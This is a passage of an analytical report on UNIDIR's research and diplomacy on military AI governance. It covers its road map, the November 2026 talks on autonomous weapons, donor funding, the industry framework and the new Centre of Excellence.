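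The ten steps are as follows.

| Level | Who acts | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral | UN member states | 1. Start a UN process on all military uses of AI |
| Regional | Bodies such as the African Union | 2. Put military AI on existing regional agendas; 3. Exchange lessons between regions |
| National | Governments and armed forces | 4. Adopt a strategy; 5. Set up review bodies; 6. Be transparent and accountable; 7. Improve data; 8. Manage systems from design to disposal; 9. Train people; 10. Update doctrine and rules of engagement |

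Most of the diplomatic proposals belong to the first step. Through the UN process, states could agree on core principles, later turn them into voluntary norms, give companies and civil society a formal role, and train officials from countries that lack expertise. They could also agree on confidence-building measures, which are the most concrete of the proposals. States could notify one another of certain exercises that involve AI so that nobody misreads them, form joint groups of technical experts, and report accidents and near misses so that others learn from them.

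Seven of the ten steps need no other country's consent. Persi Paoli and colleagues want military rules to make commanders answer for AI systems just as they answer for human subordinates. They want armed forces to keep logs of decisions about AI systems, to call in technical experts after an accident, and to write training requirements into contracts. Disposal also matters, because an old system that reaches the illegal market can end up with an armed group. These steps are sensible, but without cost estimates or deadlines they give little help to a small defence ministry that cannot afford all seven and must decide which to do first.

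### Borrowing from the rules for cyberspace

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for turning principles into voluntary norms. According to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*, a UN group of government experts agreed 11 voluntary norms in 2015, which all member states later reaffirmed. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (September 2026) looks for lessons in this process for military AI, especially on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building.

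Judging by their content, some of the 11 norms would transfer to military AI much more easily than others. The cooperative norms look the most promising. Under them, states promise to report software flaws and protect the supply chain, and military AI also relies on suppliers and on software that can have flaws. The road map's proposal for reporting near misses is similar. The norms on respecting human rights would transfer too, but they would add little to the law that already applies.

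The norms against damaging another state's critical infrastructure or attacking cyber emergency response teams are a poor fit for military AI. They protect particular targets, while the concern with military AI is mostly how a state attacks and who makes the decision, regardless of the target. Under another norm, states should weigh all the relevant information before blaming anyone for a cyber incident. This norm would need an addition for autonomous systems, because the victim would have to determine both who caused the incident and whether anyone intended it.

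UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* concludes that governance of the overlap between AI and cybersecurity does not clearly fit into the UN's framework for cyberspace, which has five parts: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building. If even this overlap fits badly, applying the whole framework to military AI is unlikely to work. The cyber norms also show the limits of voluntary agreement, since states continued to hack each other after agreeing to them in 2015.

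### How research reaches the negotiators

UNIDIR wrote a briefing note to help states formulate their views under resolution 79/239 before the deadline of 11 April 2025 (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025). This was its most direct attempt to help governments, and it may well have had more effect than any of the longer reports, because a ministry with no AI specialist had to write something and the note was available. Its influence is also the hardest to trace, because governments seldom credit the source of a paragraph, so someone would have to compare the note with the submissions line by line.

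UNIDIR also made its own formal submission, an early version of the road map with the same title. In the submission's summary, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues proposed a UN platform that would adapt existing AI principles to military use and develop confidence-building measures. The summary of the July version adds that the principles could become voluntary norms and a foundation for "future multilateral instruments". UNIDIR published the road map after the deadline for states' submissions, but in time for the autumn debate that produced resolution 80/58.

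The Secretary-General cited Afina's *Kaleidoscope* in a report, A/80/237, that is separate from the compilation of states' views, A/80/78. The citation is evidence that UN officials use the research, but it does not show that any government changed its mind. Evidence of that would be a delegation that changed its position after reading a UNIDIR paper, or wording in a resolution that came from one.

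UNIDIR's influence may be clearest in the road map's call for a regular UN dialogue on military AI, which the exchanges of June 2026 partly met. But officials had discussed the same idea at the 2023 Innovations Dialogue, so UNIDIR may have been passing on existing demand as much as creating it.

### The November 2026 decision on autonomous weapons

The longer-running talks on LAWS reached a decision in November 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, facing a deadline, met in Geneva for a review conference. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching them. Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots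 published a news item headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. However, the convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording changed over the last days of the talks. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain. Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and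 restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three.

States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left its legal status undecided. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed less favourably. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

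Løvold's account is partisan, since the newsletter's publisher, Lex International, wants a treaty. Other reporting confirms the outcome, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker text to opposition from arms-producing states such as Russia and the United States. It is less certain how much each country was to blame. Løvold's headline names both, but nearly all the detail about the final night concerns Russia, whose chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

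This case shows the limits of UNIDIR's research. The institute had published on autonomy for years, and its scenario compendium came out in July, two months before the expert group's September session. But the dispute in November was over a verb whose meaning everyone in the room understood. Research can help a delegation form a view on a weapon, but it is of little help once the delegation's government has told it to refuse.

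### Voluntary norms or a treaty

Persi Paoli and colleagues make the most developed case for voluntary norms on military AI. States have already accepted principles by consensus, for instance in UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and in the LAWS expert group, so they would not have to start from nothing. They could add technical guidance later, for example on testing, as the UN did when it supplemented its programme on small arms with an instrument for tracing them. Governments can also revise a code of conduct more easily than a treaty, which helps when the technology changes every few months.

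Persi Paoli and colleagues expressly leave room for binding rules on particular uses, so their argument does not rule out a treaty on LAWS. They also think a general framework would help the specialised talks keep to their subject. Russia and the United States, by contrast, want to avoid binding rules because, according to ABC News, they want more freedom to develop the weapons. Some states think existing humanitarian law is enough if armed forces apply it properly.

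Guterres, the seven sponsors of the November proposal, Stop Killer Robots and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, want binding rules on LAWS. Their main argument is that the rules should come soon, because governments will be much less willing to give up these weapons once armed forces have deployed them widely. Activists say this has not happened yet, though armed forces have used drones that strike on their own in a few conflicts. Supporters also want somebody to be accountable when a machine kills, and victims could not enforce a voluntary code.

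Under the convention, any state can veto a treaty on autonomous weapons, so the most reluctant state sets the terms. Løvold concludes that governments serious about the problem must now negotiate elsewhere. They would have support to build on, since Stop Killer Robots reports in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* that a large majority backed a text in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The 1997 landmine ban also came about outside the convention. Most states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. An agreement on autonomous weapons without them would leave out some of the states most likely to build and use such weapons.

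Nobody in the November talks proposed a treaty on logistics software or decision aids, and voluntary norms are probably the most that states will accept for these uses for now. The case for voluntary norms is weaker for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), because the expert group has already adopted guiding principles and most states still want something firmer.

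## Partnerships, funding and the Centre of Excellence

### Who pays for the work

Voluntary contributions provide most of UNIDIR's funding. According to the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), its revenue was $12.7 million in 2025, down from $14.3 million in 2024. Voluntary contributions made up $11.1 million of the 2025 total, or 87 per cent, and the UN's regular budget supplied $786,442. UNIDIR spent $13.6 million that year and covered the difference with funds from earlier years.

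UNIDIR tells prospective donors on its *Funding and support* page that its 44 donors in 2025 included all five permanent members of the Security Council. But European governments and the European Union gave about four-fifths of the voluntary contributions. China, Russia and the United States together gave less than 3 per cent, and UNIDIR refunded $299,830 to the United States, twice what that country paid that year.

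The accounts do not break donations down by programme, so they do not show what the AI work costs. The Security and Technology Programme is the largest, with 20.5 of the institute's 77 posts. In their 2024 policy brief, Afina and Persi Paoli credit eight governments and Microsoft with funding the programme. UNIDIR's *Peace and security in the age of neurotechnologies* (2025) lists nearly the same group as co-sponsors of the 2025 Innovations Dialogue.

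| Funder | Programme funder, 2024 brief | Co-sponsor, 2025 Dialogue | Contribution to all of UNIDIR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | Yes | $2,026,287 |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | $1,966,585 |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | $952,639 |
| Norway | Yes | Yes | $930,462 |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | $920,408 |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | $575,000 |
| South Korea | Yes | No | $453,400 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | $388,085 |
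| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | $250,000 |
| Czechia | Yes | Yes | $6,996 |

Microsoft is the only company on either list. Its $250,000 was about 2 per cent of all voluntary contributions. If the whole sum went to the Security and Technology Programme and the programme's share of spending matches its share of staff, Microsoft paid for roughly 7 per cent of the programme. UNIDIR could replace this money more easily than Germany's contribution.

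Donors also influence what UNIDIR studies. In 2025 they tied 44 per cent of their money tightly to particular purposes, down from 59 per cent in 2024, and another 49 per cent loosely to a programme. UNIDIR could spend the remaining 7 per cent as it saw fit. In an earlier report to the General Assembly, it described unstable voluntary funding and the decline in unrestricted money as a risk to its autonomy.

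The UN's budget cuts have had a modest effect on UNIDIR so far. The Secretary-General proposed reducing the UN's regular budget for 2026 by 15.1 per cent, according to IISD's *UN revises 2026 programme budget estimates, responds to UN80 Initiative*. UNIDIR faces a possible cut of 20 per cent to its UN grant, or about $157,000, and has asked for an exemption. The grant pays for the director, the executive officer, quarterly briefings for the UN's regional groups and three events a year in non-OECD countries. An assessment in December 2024 had found that the UN should pay for five more senior posts. UNIDIR has since frozen new posts, restricted travel and left the deputy director's job vacant. On cautious assumptions, it expects to spend $4.2 million more than it receives in 2027, which would reduce its balance to $6.4 million.

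UN80, the reform programme behind the cuts, may matter more for the institute's independence. In September 2026 the General Assembly endorsed the merger of two UN training bodies (UNSSC, *General Assembly adopts resolution endorsing merger*, 2026), which left UNIDIR out. But UNIDIR's trustees have heard about plans to bring its work closer to that of the UN's disarmament office. According to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), the plans are meant to preserve the institute's "research independence". Doing both could be hard, because the office supports negotiations among states and UNIDIR may need to criticise how those negotiations are going.

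### States, scientists and civil society as partners

Governments also contribute by hosting events. Kenya hosted the African consultations on responsible military AI in 2024 and 2025, and Switzerland and Pakistan co-hosted a briefing on the Centre of Excellence. UNIDIR also advised the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, the three hosts of the REAIM summits, and all three funded it in 2025. The same government can therefore be UNIDIR's donor, its client and a party to the discussions it runs.

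The AI Policy Portal, one of three tools meant for officials, dates from May 2023, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Portal* (2023). It is an online map with a profile of each of the 193 UN member states and of various regional organisations. A country's profile links to its AI strategies, the agencies responsible and its cooperation agreements. Users can compare countries and see which ones lack, say, a military AI policy. The entries come from official public sources and documents that governments submit, according to UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Portal* (2024). A state with a secret policy therefore looks much like a state with none. In 2024 the portal team's funders included Russia and Microsoft.

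For 2025, UNIDIR reports more than 60,000 views from more than 55,000 users for this portal and its cybersecurity counterpart combined. That is barely more than one view per user. Most visitors probably looked something up and left, which is a reasonable way to use a reference site, but the figures do not show how many of them worked for governments. (The same report has a fuller count for AISE25 than the conference's own page: over 500 people in Geneva and another 6,000 online.)

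A ministry that finds a gap in its own profile can turn to UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024), which Afina wrote after focus groups with states and advice from RAISE members. Few national AI strategies deal with defence. The first part of the guidelines takes a government through 19 procedural steps, from defining the strategy's purpose to adopting it, and then through implementation and review. One step is to decide whether to publish the strategy. The second part covers 12 subjects, including data, procurement from abroad, legal compliance, surveillance and what to do after an accident.

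Afina intended the guidelines to build expertise in states that are starting out and to serve as a checklist for those that already have a strategy. They are deliberately not prescriptive, and each state decides how to answer the questions they raise. UNIDIR invited comments in October 2024 and was still calling the text a draft in June 2026. In an overview of its AI work that month, UNIDIR did not name any state that had used the guidelines.

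The Women in AI Fellowship trains diplomats in person. From 8 to 12 June 2026, 33 women from 32 countries and one regional organisation spent a week in Geneva studying the technology, humanitarian law, bias and UN diplomacy, with exercises in governing military AI. UNIDIR (2026) reports receiving over 200 applications from 100 countries, so about one applicant in six got a place. Twelve governments and Microsoft funded the course. It ended three days before states met for the informal exchanges on military AI, which was good timing for any fellow sent to them by her government. UNIDIR also reports very positive feedback from participants, though the number still working on AI a year or two later would be better evidence of the course's value.

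Scientific bodies contribute expertise and sometimes a venue. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that works in partnership with the Swiss and Geneva authorities, co-hosted the 2024 Dialogue on quantum technologies at Campus Biotech, where it has its offices. GESDA (2024) runs its own quantum initiative, so it had knowledge of the subject and a stake in it. In July 2026 UNIDIR (2026) signed a partnership agreement with Tsinghua University in Beijing, which already had a member in RAISE. Civil society groups take part mainly as speakers and members of expert groups, and UNIDIR has invited them to help draft its guidelines for companies.

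### Guidelines for companies

Some decisions that determine how a military AI system behaves are made long before an officer uses it. The company that builds target-recognition software may choose the training images, set the confidence threshold for marking a vehicle, and decide whether the operator's screen shows any uncertainty. It may write the updates after delivery. An army that buys the software inherits these choices and may not know about them.

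UNIDIR is trying to influence companies at this stage through its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office (OHCHR) launched the drafting of the framework at the REAIM summit in February 2026. UNIDIR's news item described it as an existing set of guidelines, but its project page, last updated on 13 August 2026, still calls the framework "proposed" and describes its contents in the future tense.

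UNIDIR plans voluntary principles and practical guidelines on responsible conduct, to give companies a common baseline and show governments what to look for when they buy. It has not yet set out specific duties, but the sources it intends to build on suggest what they might be. One is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should identify, prevent and account for the harm that their operations and business relationships do to human rights (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026, *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*). For targeting software, that might mean checking who the customer is, testing the product in the conditions where the customer will use it, and following up reports of civilian deaths.

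UNIDIR wants governments, companies, academics and civil society to write the framework together. It names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors, and others have asked not to be listed. Before the launch, UNIDIR and OHCHR held a closed-door meeting with industry representatives on how their products could be misused and where testing falls short. Participants could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it. Such rules make people more candid, but they also prevent outsiders from telling which company asked for which wording. The group involved is fairly small, since Microsoft, Hitachi America and OHCHR all have people in RAISE as well.

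The framework has no penalties for companies that ignore it. A company can help write it and then disregard it, because contributing implies neither endorsement nor a binding commitment. The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies, but it exempts systems made only for military use. Pressure to comply would most likely come from customers. If defence ministries wrote the guidelines into their contracts, a supplier that didn't meet them could lose the sale or break the contract. Afina and Persi Paoli had already advised states in 2024 to find incentives for companies to comply. Until governments do that, the framework will mostly affect companies already inclined to be careful.

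### The Centre of Excellence

UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June 2026, the last day of the informal exchanges and the day before AISE26. *A new home for AI governance* (2026), a UNIDIR interview for the launch, describes the Centre as the umbrella for the institute's work on AI and security. The eight people on the Centre's team, apart from UNIDIR's director, all work for the Security and Technology Programme, one of them jointly with another programme. The Centre is therefore largely a new structure for existing staff, at least for now.

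Its work has three pillars. "Knowledge" covers research, including watching for new risks and mapping policy gaps. "Dialogue" means bringing together governments, companies, academics and civil society, especially in the long intervals between summits and UN meetings. "Action" covers training, guidance and toolkits. The fellowship and the draft guidelines could each come under more than one pillar.

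UNIDIR runs the Centre, and an advisory council provides expert input. UNIDIR has also opened a Forum to governments, companies, international organisations, academics and civil society groups that want to exchange views and work together. Neither the council nor the Forum has any stated power to decide what the Centre does. That protects the staff from pressure by members, but it also means a small state or campaign group in the Forum can do little more than offer an opinion.

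It is less clear who founded the Centre. UNIDIR (2026) invited guests to a launch reception with a Swiss state secretary and "selected representatives of our founding partners", whom it did not name. Switzerland and Pakistan had co-hosted a briefing that morning, which shows that they supported the project but not that they founded it. Earlier in the year, the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva had given UNIDIR $1.2 million, the second-largest contribution UNIDIR received in the first quarter. The accounts do not say what the money was for. It may have helped to pay for the new centre in Geneva, but that is a guess from the timing and the foundation's name.

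The Centre's first research priorities are agentic AI, the effects of AI on cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads the Security and Technology Programme, also announced closer work with industry, guidance for national strategies on AI and defence, and a lexicon of AI security. The research topics are timely, but the guidance and lexicon are older commitments. UNIDIR promised a lexicon and published the draft guidelines in 2024. If the Centre finishes both, it will be some evidence that the new structure makes a difference.

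UNIDIR's website lists four earlier activities under the Centre: the Global Conference, RAISE, the industry framework and the AI Policy Portal. The Innovations Dialogue and the Women in AI Fellowship are outside the Centre, and the fellowship comes under the institute's training academy.

### Independence from sponsors

UNIDIR calls the Centre a "sustained, neutral and inclusive home" for discussion of AI and security. The claim of neutrality between states has some support. The donors include Russia and the United States, which resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, as well as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which proposed negotiating them. No government pays for as much as a fifth of the voluntary budget. The dependence on European funding as a whole is a weakness, however, and a Chinese or Indian official could fairly ask whether European concerns determine which projects get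 money.

Corporate involvement raises a different problem, because Microsoft is helping to write standards for a market in which it competes. It sells cloud computing to the US military and helps to draft the industry framework. It also funds the programme, co-sponsored the Dialogue and runs RAISE with UNIDIR. The other named contributors have an interest in defence technology too.

Published criticism has mostly concerned issues other than UNIDIR's sponsors. Chantal Joris of ARTICLE 19 and Ilia Siatitsa and Tomaso Falchetta of Privacy International, two human rights organisations, complain that the informal exchanges in June paid too little attention to companies. Most of the big technology firms in the sector took no active part. The three want future talks to cover both states' duty to regulate companies and companies' responsibility to respect human rights. They do not criticise UNIDIR,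 and they cite with approval Persi Paoli's advice to build on existing rules for civilian AI. UNIDIR's sponsors seem to have drawn no similar published criticism that names the institute.

Afina and Persi Paoli argue for including companies. Much of the research and investment in military AI is private, so diplomats who exclude industry may write rules that nobody can apply. Companies that take part also commit themselves publicly to responsible conduct, and investors and customers can then hold them to it. On this argument, some conflict of interest is acceptable because diplomats need companies' knowledge of how the technology works.

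Sponsors are more likely to influence the choice of subject than to dictate a conclusion. A company can more easily support a project on voluntary guidelines than one on its legal liability for unlawful deaths, and an institute that needs donors may propose the first without being asked. Joris and colleagues warn that ethical principles cannot replace binding human rights law. That warning applies to the industry framework, even though UNIDIR says it will ground the text in international law and OHCHR is a partner.

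In the 2024 policy brief, which Microsoft helped to fund, Afina and Persi Paoli recommend "red lines" for military AI, which a supplier might not welcome. But they also want those lines to avoid exaggerated fears, and they want countries to recognise one another's regulations, partly because this would lower compliance costs. All of this advice is defensible, and a supplier could accept it.

UNIDIR replies to such doubts mainly by describing itself as independent and by printing a disclaimer in its reports. Readers can't learn from the disclaimer how UNIDIR chose the subject or who commented on the draft. The yearly table of donations is more useful, and many think tanks publish less. UNIDIR could be as open about the industry framework by naming every contributor and publishing each draft with the comments on it. Some companies would probably withdraw, but governments would have more reason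 to trust the text.

### Overlap with other forums

States can now discuss military AI at the UN General Assembly, in the talks on autonomous weapons, at the REAIM summits and at UNIDIR's own events. Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy call this a patchwork. In *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), they argue that the June exchanges could lead to a single, more permanent forum for governments, though they expect the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult. Their summary does not mention UNIDIR, but a new centre with a new Forum could be criticised for adding to the patchwork.

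Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, said in the launch interview that efforts to govern AI run in parallel without connecting well, and that they need better coordination but do not need one unified framework. Persi Paoli added that few of the many AI initiatives focus on peace and security. UNIDIR promises that the Centre will complement existing initiatives by providing continuity between them and making it easier for developing countries to take part.

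Continuity is the best of these arguments. The June exchanges lasted three days and REAIM has held three summits in three years, while the Centre has permanent staff who can keep track of what was agreed and what was left open. Because the Centre does not negotiate, it would not compete with the forum that Vestner and Cleobury have in mind, and it could do research for that forum.

The overlap with REAIM is harder to dismiss. In REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), the summit's participants say its "distinct added value" is bringing together industry, technical, legal and other experts to develop practical ideas. UNIDIR describes the Centre's value in much the same terms. UNIDIR also helped design REAIM's regional consultations, so each at least knows what the other is doing. But a foreign ministry with one official on the subject has more meetings to attend with each new forum. The Centre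 would help such a ministry most by replacing some of the existing meetings. So far, UNIDIR has kept both RAISE and the Global Conference and added the Forum.
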